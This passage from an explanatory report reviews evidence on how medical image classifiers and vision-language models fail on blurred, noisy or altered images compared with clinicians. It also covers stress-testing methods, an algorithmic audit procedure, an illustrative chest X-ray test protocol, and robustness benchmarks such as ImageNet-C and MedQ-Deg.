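where D is the wave's frequency, higher for finer detail, and D₀ sets the severity of the blur. A wave with a frequency of D₀ keeps 61% of its strength and one twice as fine keeps 14%, while the broadest waves are almost unchanged. The researchers used nine levels, from no blur to a severity of 4 mm measured on the breast.

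Ten radiologists read the same 720 screening exams, which covered 1,440 breasts, 62 of which had cancer. Each radiologist saw each exam once, at a random level of blur, and decided whether each breast contained a cancer. The researchers also trained five copies of a network on sharp images and ran them on every exam at every level of blur. They repeated the work with a different network design, and the results supported the same conclusions.

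Radiologists differ in how readily they report cancer, and exams differ in difficulty, so the researchers had to separate the effect of blur from both. They modelled the log-odds of a positive reading as a sum of four terms:

log-odds = b + μ + γ + ν

Here b depends on the type of lesion, μ on the individual exam and ν on the reader's habits with that type of lesion. The term of interest is γ, the effect of a given level of blur on a given type of lesion. The team also measured how well each group's readings separated cancers from other cases.

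The effect of blur depended on the type of lesion. Microcalcifications are tiny specks of calcium that blur erases, so both radiologists and networks became less confident and less able to pick out the malignant ones. Soft tissue lesions, such as masses, are larger, and blurring them had almost no effect on the radiologists but made the networks less confident and less accurate. Pooling the two types hid this difference by making radiologists and networks appear about equally robust.

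Blur could have harmed the networks by removing information they needed or by making the images unfamiliar. To find out which, the team trained new networks on blurred mammograms and tested them at the same level of blur. For soft tissue lesions, the new networks separated cancers from other cases about as well as the original ones had on sharp images. The blurred images therefore still contained enough information, and the original networks had come to rely on fine detail that they didn't need. For microcalcifications, retraining made only a small difference, because the blur had removed needed information. Even for microcalcifications, the retrained networks handled blur better than the radiologists did, which the team suggests could be a significant advantage in clinics.

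The researchers also tested where the networks found this detail. Seven radiologists marked up to three suspicious regions on each image in 120 of the exams, and the researchers blurred either the inside of those regions or everything outside them. For soft tissue lesions, blurring the outside harmed the networks' performance about as much as blurring the whole image. So the networks had been relying on fine detail in parts of the breast that the radiologists didn't consider suspicious. Some of that detail might be a real sign of cancer that radiologists have never learned to use, but a small movement by the patient can erase it.

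The study supports the idea that poor images provoke errors that clinicians wouldn't make, though it doesn't count any such errors. The radiologists made 7,200 readings of 6,480 combinations of exam and blur, or about 1.1 each. That is enough to estimate the average effect of blur but far too few to show that nearly all radiologists would have read a given blurred image correctly. The study also included only 30 malignant soft tissue lesions. The filter blurs evenly in all directions, whereas a moving patient blurs the image along the direction of movement. The researchers expect the two to have similar effects, because networks have responded similarly to different kinds of blur in other research.

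### People and networks on everyday photographs

Far more data exist for everyday photographs than for medical images, because researchers can test anyone and don't have to recruit radiologists. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared people with three then well-known networks on 12 kinds of image manipulation. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of patterned noise to limit further processing in the brain, and then chose which of 16 categories it belonged to, such as dog, car or bottle. This makes the human results conservative, since radiologists can look for as long as they like.

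People and networks performed similarly on images with colours removed or changed. People did better with every other distortion, by a small margin for low contrast and a larger one for noise, blur and rotation. As the images got worse, people still spread their answers over the 16 categories, but the networks increasingly favoured a few. Under strong noise, one network, ResNet-152, classified almost every picture as a bottle. If a diagnostic classifier failed in the same way, a clinic with a noisy scanner might get a long run of identical results, and staff could easily mistake a run of "healthy" results for good news.

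Training on degraded pictures helped only with the kinds of degradation included in the training. Networks trained on one kind beat people on that kind. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did little better than guessing on uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount. The two look much alike to a person. Even networks trained on eight kinds of image at once scored only 11 to 14% on a type of noise left out of the training, where guessing would score about 6% and a network trained on that noise scored over 70%. These results are a reason for caution about manufacturers' claims to have trained a product on noisy images, because the noise in a particular hospital may be of another kind.

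Newer networks soon closed the accuracy gap between people and the networks of 2018. In the 2021 study, Geirhos and colleagues tested 52 models and 90 people on 17 sets of altered images, again with brief viewing. The most accurate model, Noisy Student, had learned from 300 million images and averaged 82.9%, well above the human average. ResNet-50, trained on about 1.3 million, averaged 55.9%. The size of the training set mattered more than the design of the network.

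The remaining errors were still unlike people's. Noisy Student's κ with people was 0.169, lower than ResNet-50's 0.208, although its accuracy may explain part of the gap, given the limits on κ that Klein and colleagues describe. CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned images, came closest to people, at 0.281. The more accurate models made more human-like mistakes on blurred pictures and four kinds of drawing-like or mixed image, but not on noise, low contrast, rotation or nine other manipulations. Larger training sets should therefore make diagnostic classifiers fail less often on poor images, but clinicians may not find the remaining failures understandable.

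### Vision-language models

Vision-language models answer questions about an image in words. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) compared such models' descriptions of everyday scenes with people's. Newer models made fewer errors of every type. Only one type remained significant, and it suggests that the models sometimes rely on different parts of the image than people do, much as the mammogram networks did. The study was not about degraded images.

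*Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on multiple-choice questions about images with 19 kinds of corruption, each at five strengths. Mild corruption sometimes raised accuracy while making the answers less reliable. This can happen because accuracy reflects only the net change. If corruption turns seven wrong answers in 100 into right ones and five right answers into wrong ones, accuracy rises by two points although 12 answers have changed. Models could also keep the same answer while assigning it a much lower probability, or become confident in a wrong one. The study used images on which corruption was already known to affect the models, so its results show how models fail rather than how often.

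A model that makes errors on poor images might still be safe if it could recognise them. *Assessing VLM Reliability for Medical Image Quality Evaluation Under Corruption and Bias* (Ouaari, Vorwalder and Pfeifer, 2026) tested 16 freely available models, five of them built for medicine, by asking them to rate the quality of medical images from 1 to 5. Coarse pixelation lowered the ratings by an average of 20.6%, but some models rated corrupted mammograms up to 31% higher than clean ones. Irrelevant text also affected the ratings. Describing a clean image as the work of a world-class institution raised its rating by 17%.

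Both studies of corrupted images compare a model's answers on those images with its answers on clean ones. They show that the models are unstable, which is a good reason to investigate further, but they do not show whether clinicians would have read the same images correctly. The Makino study is still the better evidence on that question, even though its networks are several years old.

### Clinicians make absurd errors too

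People also overlook things that should be impossible to miss. In 2013, Drew and colleagues at the Harvard Visual Attention Lab asked 24 experienced radiologists to search five chest CT scans for lung nodules. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times larger than the average nodule, into the last scan. According to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, 20 of the 24 radiologists didn't report it. They spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the slices that contained it, and eye tracking showed that 12 of them had looked directly at it.

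Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something obvious while concentrating on another task. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* found five studies of the effect in radiology. Some used unexpected findings that, unlike a gorilla, would matter to a patient, such as a large breast mass.

A panel's verdict also depends on what its members are looking for. Most of the radiologists missed the gorilla, so a panel given the same task would classify it as hard to see. But nearly all of the radiologists would presumably have pointed to it if asked whether anything in the scan looked strange. Investigators should therefore give panels the question that a clinician would face in practice.

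A fair comparison between clinicians and a classifier also depends on whose errors guide the choice of images. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) discusses an experiment in which researchers cropped photographs until most people could no longer recognise the object. The last small crop reduced people's accuracy by about 0.71 and machines' accuracy by 0.14, and the researchers concluded that people use visual features that machines lack. When other researchers chose the crops by where a network failed, the network had the larger drop in accuracy. Similarly, an audit that starts from a classifier's errors will find images that look easy to clinicians, and an audit of clinicians' errors would find some that the classifier gets right.

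The objection is correct that radiologists also make absurd errors. The important difference is in how the errors are distributed. Most classifiers give the same score every time they process the same file, and every hospital with the same version has the same network, so a second copy of such a classifier would never catch the first copy's mistake. Four of the 24 radiologists, however, reported the gorilla, and a randomly chosen pair of them would have included at least one of those four about 31% of the time.

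A software fault can concentrate errors in one group of patients, even if the software makes no more errors than radiologists would. Suppose a fault affects one image in 10,000, and hospitals run the software on five million images a year. About 500 patients will get a wrong result, the same number as if radiologists made absurd errors at that rate. The radiologists' errors would be scattered among many kinds of patient and image, but if the software's fault depended on the noise from one model of scanner, all 500 errors would fall on patients of the clinics that own that model. A patient who sent the same scan to a second hospital with the same software would get the same wrong result.

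Buying software from two companies may not solve this. Geirhos and colleagues found that two networks of different designs, both trained on ImageNet, had a κ of 0.74 on sketches, compared with 0.44 for two networks of the same design trained on different images. If that holds for medical images, two manufacturers that trained on the same public collection of X-rays could sell products with many of the same faults.

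Having the same fault in every copy also has advantages. A manufacturer that finds the fault can correct it everywhere with one update, which is not possible with radiologists. Because every copy behaves like the one in the laboratory, a test before sale can also reveal a fault that hospitals would otherwise discover one patient at a time.

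## Stress tests on altered and unusual images

A manufacturer can look for such faults before sale with a stress test, which uses altered or deliberately difficult images. It is meant to find failures, whereas an ordinary test estimates average accuracy. The stress test is still needed after a good result on the ordinary test, because networks with the same average accuracy can behave very differently on difficult images, even when they differ only by chance.

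### Identical training, different behaviour

Training a network involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the images. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained the same networks many times, varying only these choices, and compared the trained copies. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on ordinary test images but behave differently on other images.

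If every collapsed lung in the training X-rays shows both a thin white line and a dark area beside it, one copy of a network might learn to look for the line and another for the dark area. Both would do equally well on similar X-rays. If a patient moved and the line blurred, only the copy that relied on the line would fail. This differs from the problem with chest drains, where the training images reward every copy for learning the same shortcut.

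The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on a much bigger collection. They tested all of them on ordinary photographs, on photographs digitally corrupted at the highest strength, and on ObjectNet, which contains photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings and positions.

| Test photographs | ResNet-50, mean accuracy (standard deviation between copies) | BiT, mean accuracy (standard deviation between copies) |
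|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The copies of ResNet-50 had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, but their accuracies varied about 24 times as much on pixelated ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs poorly predicted its accuracy on corrupted ones, and accuracy on one type of corruption did not reliably predict accuracy on another. BiT was more accurate on every test, but its copies still differed much more on the stress tests than on ordinary photographs.

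The team found the same pattern in a classifier for diabetic eye disease. They made ten copies that differed only in the random weights at the start of the last stage of training, and tested them on retinal photographs from a type of camera that was absent from the training images. The copies' AUCs varied more on the new camera than on the standard test set. Small sets give more variable results, and the new camera's set had 287 images compared with 3,712, but a statistical test suggested that size alone was unlikely to explain the difference (p = 0.007). The team also compared the calibration of two copies, meaning how closely their scores matched the actual frequency of disease. It was nearly identical on each of the four familiar cameras but clearly different on the new one. So if a clinic bought a new type of camera, the reliability of its results could depend on which copy the manufacturer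 had sold it.

The evidence from a second medical example, a classifier for skin conditions, is weaker. Ten copies of the classifier varied more in their accuracy on particular skin types than in their overall accuracy. For three of the four skin types the team checked, chance could easily explain the variation. The exception was type IV on the Fitzpatrick scale, which grades skin by its response to sunlight (p = 0.03). With four checks, at least one result like that would occur by chance about 11% of the time, and the team calls the analysis exploratory.

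Underspecification means that a stress test of one version of a model doesn't cover a retrained version, even if average accuracy hasn't changed. It also means that a manufacturer can improve robustness without losing accuracy. It could train ten copies, stress-test them all and sell the one that performs best. It would then have to test that copy again on fresh images, because the best of ten scores is usually a little too high by chance.

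### Melanoma classifiers on repeat photographs

The table above compares averages, so it can't show how many individual results changed. To find that out, researchers compare a model's result on each image with its results on altered copies, which D'Amour and colleagues call a contrastive evaluation. In *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence*, Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021) did this with classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless moles.

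They trained four classifiers on different mixes of photographs and reported mainly on the one trained on all of them. On three sets of photographs that dermatologists had also read, it did about as well as the dermatologists did on average. One of these sets came from a veterans' hospital in San Francisco and contained 101 lesions from consecutive cases that doctors had referred to dermatologists for a remote opinion. The team set the operating point for these images at a melanoma probability of 20.9%, where the classifier's sensitivity matched the dermatologists'.

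Clinics usually photograph a lesion several times, from different angles or distances. The classifier gave a positive result on one photograph and a negative result on another from the same visit for 24 (30%) of the 79 of the veterans' lesions that had more than one photograph. The team also rotated the images, flipped them horizontally and changed their brightness and contrast. These alterations reversed the result for 16 of the 101 lesions (15.8%), and for 6.5% to 22% of lesions across all the test sets. The size of the effect surprised the researchers, because they had trained the classifier on the same kinds of alteration. Averaging the classifier's scores over several altered copies of each image did not improve its AUC.

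Not all of these reversals are implausible errors. The median change in melanoma probability was only 0.014, so many of the lesions that changed result were probably close to the operating point. The team also didn't ask the dermatologists to read the altered copies or to assess each repeat photograph separately. Dermatologists would be very unlikely to change their minds because a picture was upside down, but they might well do so after seeing a lesion from a different angle. Even so, patients could reasonably object to a result that depends on which of two photographs the nurse uploads.

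The classifier was also overconfident. Its accuracy was 90.7% on development images the team had held back from training, and a clinic would reasonably have expected about the same. On the veterans' images, it classified 78 of 101 lesions correctly (77.2%), a shortfall very unlikely to be due to chance. On a separate set of 100 hand-picked, high-quality images, one of its eight most confident answers was wrong.

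The team then tried images of two conditions absent from the training data: actinic keratosis, a rough patch caused by sun damage, and seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless wart-like growth. The classifier could only answer "melanoma" or "mole", and it called these growths melanoma about as confidently as it did real melanomas. Versions trained to decline difficult cases were no better at avoiding errors than the standard ones.

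These were research models, not intended for clinical use. Most of the patients were older and white. A commercial developer with more varied photographs might well do better, but a buyer could not tell from its AUC and sensitivity figures whether it had.

### Alterations of increasing strength

Progressive stress testing applies each alteration at several strengths to measure how quickly a classifier gets worse. In *Robustness Stress Testing in Medical Image Classification*, Islam, Li and Glocker (2023) used six strengths of each of five alterations: brightness, contrast, sharpness, blur and gamma correction, which lightens or darkens the mid-tones. They trained networks on 76,205 chest X-rays from CheXpert, a public collection, and tested them on 38,240 others and on X-rays from a second collection. They did the same with 52,710 photographs of skin lesions from five sites.

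On unaltered CheXpert images, DenseNet-121, a conventional network, had an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88 for fluid around the lung, depending on the group of patients. A vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a set of patches, had an AUC of 0.87 to 0.88. A buyer with only these figures would have had no reason to prefer either. When the researchers altered the images, the AUC changed little in most cases, but sensitivity and the false-alarm rate at a fixed operating point shifted, often rising or falling together. These shifts were much larger for DenseNet than for the transformer. The Adelaide hip classifier's scores had shifted similarly at Stanford, and a slight change in contrast might produce the same effect within one hospital.

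The transformer's advantage came partly from pretraining on ImageNet, without which it was substantially less stable. Adding altered images to the training data made DenseNet more robust, particularly to the kinds of alteration included, but some networks trained this way then did worse for women. The effects of the alterations also differed between findings, and between Black patients and others. A manufacturer that fixes one weakness therefore has to repeat the whole test, including the comparison of subgroups.

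Islam and colleagues took their alterations from a standard software library and do not report checking whether radiologists could still read the altered images. Some of the failures on strongly altered images may therefore involve images that a radiologist could not read either.

### A prize-winning bone-age model

Doctors estimate a child's bone age from a hand X-ray to check whether the skeleton is maturing normally. In 2017, a model from the company 16 Bit won a Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) contest in this task. Santomartino and colleagues later stress-tested the model in a study listed on its RSNA information card (RSNA, 2024). They rotated and flipped the X-rays, changed their brightness, contrast and resolution, inverted black and white, and added the "L" or "R" marker that radiographers use to show the side of the body.

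According to AuntMinnie's *Bone age prediction models may not perform as well in real world*, the model's estimates had a concordance of 0.991 with the radiologists' (1 would be perfect agreement), and it did well in external validation on X-rays from outside the contest. On altered images, including some with changes as ordinary as a side marker, its estimates were inconsistent and it made more errors large enough to matter clinically. The recommendations in *Stress Testing Deep Learning Models* include more varied training data, a check for unfamiliar images and minimum standards of image quality.

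Varied training data can help. *Iterations on a Classic* (2024) describes a new bone-age network that was trained on extensively altered X-rays and then tested on X-rays altered by the same procedure. The network's average error was 5.6 months, compared with 6.8 months published for the contest winner. The result is encouraging, but the test included no kind of alteration that was new to the network. The experiments with everyday photographs showed that networks trained on one kind of noise can do little better than guess on another.

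### Rare and atypical skin lesions

Stress tests can also use real images of unusual cases. Anriot and colleagues published a large test of this kind in *JAMA Dermatology* in June 2026. Each of its 1,117 cases had a photograph of the skin, a magnified image taken through a dermoscope, and notes on the patient. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), the team deliberately included rare and atypical tumours that often challenge clinicians. The team also kept the uneven image quality of ordinary practice. Between March 2023 and August 2025, 652 physicians took the test, some more than once. The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* gives the main results.

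| Reader | Accuracy across nine diagnostic categories |
|---|---|
| Physicians with under 1 year's experience of dermoscopy | 59.1% |
| All physicians | 65.9% |
| Physicians with over 10 years' experience | 74.2% |
| Older neural network | 56.7% |
| PanDerm, a newer model, with dermoscope images only | 72.2% |
| PanDerm with photographs and patient notes as well | 66.3% |

PanDerm was more accurate than physicians with less than three years' experience but less accurate than the most experienced group. The version that also received photographs and notes did worse than the one without them, although a clinician would expect the extra information to help.

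When the question was only whether a lesion was malignant, PanDerm did much better than the physicians overall. Its specificity was 94%, against the physicians' 65%, and its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 0.82, against their 0.65. If both of PanDerm's figures come from the same decision threshold, its sensitivity was about 70%, meaning it missed about 30% of malignant lesions. Experts had the highest sensitivity.

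Luc Thomas, the dermatologist who led the study with Anriot, thinks most earlier contests between AI and doctors were "kind of unfair to human beings". In an interview in HMP Global Learning Network's *Experienced Dermatologists Continue to Outperform Artificial Intelligence in Skin Cancer Diagnosis*, he said the new test went beyond melanomas and moles to include other benign and malignant growths, including very rare ones such as Merkel cell tumours. The AI systems did worse than in the earlier contests, but part of the drop must come from having to choose among nine categories instead of two.

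The study is good evidence that the mix of cases in a test set can determine whether AI or experts perform better, but much weaker evidence about implausible errors. The rare tumours were difficult for physicians too, so many of the software's mistakes on them were presumably ordinary. An investigator looking for implausible errors would start with the lesions that nearly all the experts got right and PanDerm got wrong.

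### Whether artificial alterations are realistic

A manufacturer could object that computer-made alterations don't resemble what happens in clinics, so failures on them are weak evidence about patients. Most of the studies above also tested some form of real variation, so we can check this objection.

Young and colleagues provide the most direct comparison, because they tested both kinds of change on images from the same hospital. Repeat photographs reversed the classifier's result for 30% of lesions (95% confidence interval about 21 to 41%), and artificial alterations reversed it for 16% (about 10 to 24%). The two figures cover somewhat different sets of lesions, and a new photograph changes the angle, lighting and focus together. But if the artificial alterations were misleading here, they made the classifier look more stable than it was.

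Islam and colleagues found that their alterations had similar effects on chest X-rays from both collections. The skin classifiers' performance also changed significantly from one real site to another.

The photograph experiments of D'Amour and colleagues give the objection more support. The copies of ResNet-50 varied about twice as much on ObjectNet, a set of real photographs, as on ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object. By contrast, pixelation at its highest strength increased the variation about 24-fold, but it also left the network with under 20% accuracy. An extreme alteration can therefore exaggerate differences that hardly matter in practice.

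The objection is therefore a good reason to choose the strengths of the alterations carefully and to test real repeat images as well, but it does not justify ignoring a failure on an image that radiologists can still read. In the bone-age test, the results on real images from elsewhere were reassuring, and the artificial alterations exposed the problem. X-rays with side markers or different brightness are not unusual.

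### The medical algorithmic audit

A stress test covers only the alterations that somebody thought of. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) proposes a procedure for working out what to test and what to do about the results. Its worked example is the Adelaide hip study, which co-author Lauren Oakden-Rayner led. Either the developer or the hospital can carry out the audit, but Liu and colleagues recommend that they do it together.

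The auditors first define the scope by writing down what the software is for, who will use it and on which patients, and how it should improve care. They also name any outcomes so serious that they should never happen, as surgeons do with operations on the wrong limb.

The next step is a failure modes and effects analysis, a method borrowed from engineering. The auditors map every step from taking the image to treating the patient, list what could go wrong at each and rank the risks. The ranking can combine severity, frequency and the chance that somebody notices the failure in time. The hip audit scored severity and frequency from 1 to 4, where a severity of 4 meant possible injury or death and a frequency of 4 meant several times a day. It left out the chance of detection because staff could not easily detect most of the failures.

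If the auditors multiply the severity and frequency scores, as engineers commonly do, a fatal error that happens at most once in six months gets the same result (4 × 1 = 4) as a harmless nuisance that happens several times a day (1 × 4 = 4). This is a poor way to rank rare, implausible errors, because their rarity cancels out their severity. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the product as a measure of safety or setting a threshold for it, and use it only to decide which risks to examine first. An auditor worried about implausible errors would do better to rank by severity alone.

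The auditors then collect documents and data, including earlier test results, a description of the training images, and a record of how images reach the software and which ones it excludes. They don't need the network's weights if the developer lets them submit new images and see the results. They usually don't need the training images either, because a network can make almost no errors on those and still do badly in use.

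The auditors review every false positive and false negative, looking for features that the errors share and for surprising individual errors. They then compare subgroups, including any that the error review suggests and ones that someone must label by hand, such as X-rays with and without a chest drain. Finally, they deliberately change the images to see what misleads the software. Liu and colleagues cite a case in which side markers and the position of the patient's shoulders could mislead a COVID-19 classifier for chest X-rays. They would also count a correct answer based on such features as an error, because it makes later errors likely.

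After testing, the auditors decide how to reduce the risks they found. A developer can retrain the network, move the operating point or narrow the product's intended use. A hospital can't change the network, but it can add human checks or stop using the software, either for certain patients or altogether. Liu and colleagues also suggest agreeing in advance on a "hard stop", a minimum performance below which the hospital withdraws the software immediately. The auditors put all of this in a report and plan the next audit.

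The procedure depends heavily on who carries it out. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that failure analyses can be incomplete and hard to reproduce, and that few clinicians have the necessary training. The audit also gives manufacturers no threshold for how many failures are too many.

### A model protocol for a chest X-ray tool

*Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) defines robustness as a model's ability to stay accurate when its input changes, but the definition doesn't specify the kind or size of the change. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) contrasts two studies of disease classifiers. One team tested software for kidney tissue against deliberate attacks, and the other tested a tuberculosis classifier from China on X-rays from the United States. Both teams called what they were testing robustness. A manufacturer should write the whole protocol before seeing its results,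 because otherwise it can usually find a definition that its product meets.

One example is a test of a triage product that checks adult chest X-rays for pneumothorax. The manufacturer fixes the software version and operating point, and an independent tester assembles 400 X-rays, half with a pneumothorax confirmed by CT. Most of the positive cases should have no chest drain. For each of six alterations, the tester makes three altered copies of every X-ray. The numbers are illustrative.

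| Alteration | What it imitates | Strengths to try |
|---|---|---|
| Added noise | A low dose or a large patient | A half, a quarter and an eighth of the original dose |
| Blur in one direction | Breathing or movement | 0.5, 1 and 2 mm |
| Reduced contrast | Different exposure or processing | Three steps |
| Rotation | A patient who is not straight | 5, 10 and 20 degrees |
| Compression | Storage or transfer between hospitals | Three levels |
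| Added side marker | Different habits among radiographers | Three sizes |

A separate study of radiologists determines which strengths count. The radiologists read X-rays at every strength, but each sees a given X-ray only once so that they can't rely on memory. A strength is readable if their accuracy falls by no more than two percentage points from their accuracy on unaltered images. If that accuracy is about 95%, 950 readings at each strength would measure the fall with a standard error of about one point. Testing 18 altered versions and the original would take about 18,000 readings, which is too many for most manufacturers. But the result depends on radiologists and X-rays, not on any product, so a professional society could do the study once for all manufacturers.

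The tester then runs the software on the originals and the readable copies. Whenever it gives a wrong result, ten radiologists who don't know that result read the same copy, mixed in with others that the software got right. They decide whether the patient has a pneumothorax, as they would in practice. If at least nine are correct, the X-ray counts as a failure for the software. If the software is wrong on several copies of one X-ray, the panel reads only the most mildly altered one.

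The failure measure is the share of X-rays with at least one confirmed failure at the operating point. AUC would be the wrong measure because it can stay steady while sensitivity falls. Counting failed copies would also be misleading, because the 7,200 altered copies come from only 400 X-rays, and 18 failures on copies of one unusual X-ray are not independent evidence.

The manufacturer and its clinical advisers set the pass limit before anyone runs the software, and they publish their reasons. For this product, the limit might be failures on 1% of the X-rays, or four of the 400, with none on large pneumothoraces. Software that makes a diagnosis without a clinician should have a stricter limit. The limit does not estimate how often the software will fail in hospitals, where most images are better than these.

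Suppose the software is wrong on 12 of the 400 originals, so its ordinary accuracy is 97%. It is right on the other 388, but for 30 of those it is wrong on a readable copy. The panel reads all 42 cases and confirms failures in two of the 12 and five of the 30. That is seven of 400, or 1.75%, so the product fails. An ordinary test would have shown only the 97% accuracy.

The tester should add one or two alterations and keep them secret, since a developer who knows the full list can train the network on it. To bring the protocol closer to clinical practice, the tester should also collect pairs of real X-rays from hospitals that retook a poor image within minutes. If the poor image is still readable, the pair works like an original and an altered copy, with real movement and noise.

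A manufacturer whose network fails can retrain it and try again, but the new version needs a complete test on X-rays that its developers haven't seen. Otherwise they could correct the seven failures one by one without fixing the underlying weakness.

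## Robustness benchmarks and their scores

A robustness benchmark is a shared set of corrupted images with a fixed scoring method, which lets anyone compare classifiers under the same conditions. Buyers can't make that comparison from tests written for individual products, because each test uses different alterations and images. Researchers built the first benchmarks for everyday photographs and later adapted them to medicine. One of the newest is for vision-language models.

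### Vision-language models on degraded images

For *MedQ-Deg*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026) assembled 24,894 multiple-choice questions about seven types of image: MRI, CT, X-ray, ultrasound, endoscopy, tissue slides and magnified photographs of skin. They tested 40 models on these questions: nine commercial models, 21 freely available general models and ten specialised in medicine. The newest date from late 2025, and their makers have since released better ones.

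The team degraded the images in 18 ways. Some, such as noise, blur and changes in brightness, can affect any image, while others imitate the faults of one kind of machine, such as the streaks in a CT scan reconstructed from too few X-ray angles. For each type of degradation, three radiologists looked at a continuous range of strengths and chose a mild one that left the features needed for diagnosis intact and a severe one that made diagnosis difficult but still possible. They then reviewed each degraded image with its question and discarded about 8.3% of the pairs, for example because the degradation had destroyed the evidence or the question's wording gave the answer away.

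| Model | Clean images | Mild degradation | Severe degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 (78B) | 74.0% | 72.5% | 68.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.4% | 69.9% | 65.2% |
| GPT-5 | 70.3% | 69.1% | 64.3% |
| Hulu-Med (14B), a medical model | 70.0% | 70.2% | 65.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.6% | 58.3% | 52.9% |
| Mean of all 40 models | 61.5% | 60.4% | 55.7% |

The average model lost 1.2 percentage points at the mild strength and 5.8 at the severe one, and no model lost more than 8.6, so the paper's descriptions of a collapse and a "cliff effect" seem too strong. The radiologists chose the severe strength because diagnosis became difficult there, so a larger fall at that strength is unsurprising. The paper gives no accuracy figures for radiologists on the same questions, so we can't tell how many of the extra errors a clinician would also have made. Machine-specific faults lowered accuracy the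 most, and changes in brightness, exposure or contrast lowered it the least.

The team also measured each model's confidence by asking it the same question ten times, with random variation in its answers switched on. Confidence on a question is

C = 1 − H / log K, where H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₖ log pₖ)

Here K is the number of options and each p is the share of the ten answers that chose that option. With four options, ten identical answers give a confidence of 1, a nine-to-one split gives 0.77 and a five-to-five split gives 0.5. The "calibration shift" is a model's average confidence minus its accuracy. It was positive for all 40 models and grew as the images got worse, because accuracy fell faster than confidence. In one example, a model found a lesion on a clean CT scan of the liver but missed it on a degraded copy where it was still visible. The model's confidence was similarly high for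 both images.

A positive shift is supposed to mean overconfidence, but the confidence score C is not a probability. If a model picked the right answer nine times in ten on every four-option question, its accuracy would be 0.9 and its confidence 0.77. The formula would rate it as underconfident, even though its answers agreed 90% of the time and were right 90% of the time. The shift grows on worse images, which is better evidence of a problem, because a clinician who repeated a question to check the answer would get little warning that the image had misled the model.

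The scoring rules also discourage caution. A reply without an option's letter counts as wrong, so a model gets no credit for saying that the image is too poor to read.

### ImageNet-C and the mean corruption error

The method of testing a fixed list of corruptions at fixed strengths comes from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. Their benchmark, ImageNet-C, applies 15 corruptions at five strengths to the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet, which makes 3.75 million images. *Improving the robustness of ImageNet classifiers using elements of human visual cognition* (2019) lists them in four groups:

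- three kinds of noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse)
- four kinds of blur (defocus, glass, motion and zoom)
- snow, frost, fog and brightness
- contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

The benchmark's score is the mean corruption error, or mCE. For each corruption c, the tester adds up the classifier's error rates E at the five strengths and divides by the same sum for a baseline classifier B:

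CE_c = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (B₁ + B₂ + B₃ + B₄ + B₅)

The mCE is the average, over the 15 corruptions, of the classifier's error rate divided by that of AlexNet, a network from 2012. A score of 100% means that the classifier is about as error-prone as AlexNet, and lower scores are better. The division keeps the hardest corruptions from dominating the average.

The following invented example has only two corruptions.

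| Corruption | Classifier's error at strengths 1 to 5 | Sum | Baseline's error at strengths 1 to 5 | Sum | CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 10, 14, 20, 28, 38% | 110 | 20, 28, 40, 56, 76% | 220 | 50% |
| Blur | 12, 16, 22, 30, 40% | 120 | 16, 22, 30, 40, 52% | 160 | 75% |

The mCE is (50% + 75%) / 2 = 62.5%.

Some of this advantage may not reflect robustness, because a classifier that makes fewer errors on clean images usually makes fewer on corrupted ones too. The relative mCE corrects for this by subtracting each classifier's clean error from its error at every corruption strength. Suppose the classifier's clean error is 4% and the baseline's is 12%. The ratio for noise becomes (110 − 20) / (220 − 60) = 56%, and the ratio for blur becomes (120 − 20) / (160 − 60) = 100%. The relative mCE is their average, 78%, so the classifier's lead over the baseline is much smaller than it is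 under the ordinary mCE. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that the relative mCE barely changed between AlexNet and the much more accurate ResNets.

The two kinds of score can rank real classifiers differently. In *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging*, Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero (2026) trained four small networks on seven public sets of medical images, with 50 training images per class. They then applied five kinds of corruption at three strengths. Their own network, ZACH-ViT, had the best average rank on corrupted images, 1.57 on a scale where 1 is best and 4 is worst. Another network, ABMIL, had an average rank of 3.14 but kept 96% of its performance on clean images, compared with ZACH-ViT's 92%. ABMIL started from a lower score on most of the datasets, so its score had less room to fall. The ordinary score is the better guide for a hospital buying a classifier, because the total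 number of errors matters more than the number added by corruption. The relative score is more useful to a developer checking whether a new design is more robust.

### Medical versions

Maron, Schlager and colleagues (2021), in *A benchmark for neural network robustness in skin cancer classification*, started with 319 biopsy-confirmed dermoscope images from Munich, 194 of melanomas and 125 of moles. They made one altered set to imitate low-quality images and another to test whether a classifier's results stay stable under small changes. All four networks they tested were vulnerable to both. The team published the images but withheld the diagnoses, so developers must submit their results for scoring.

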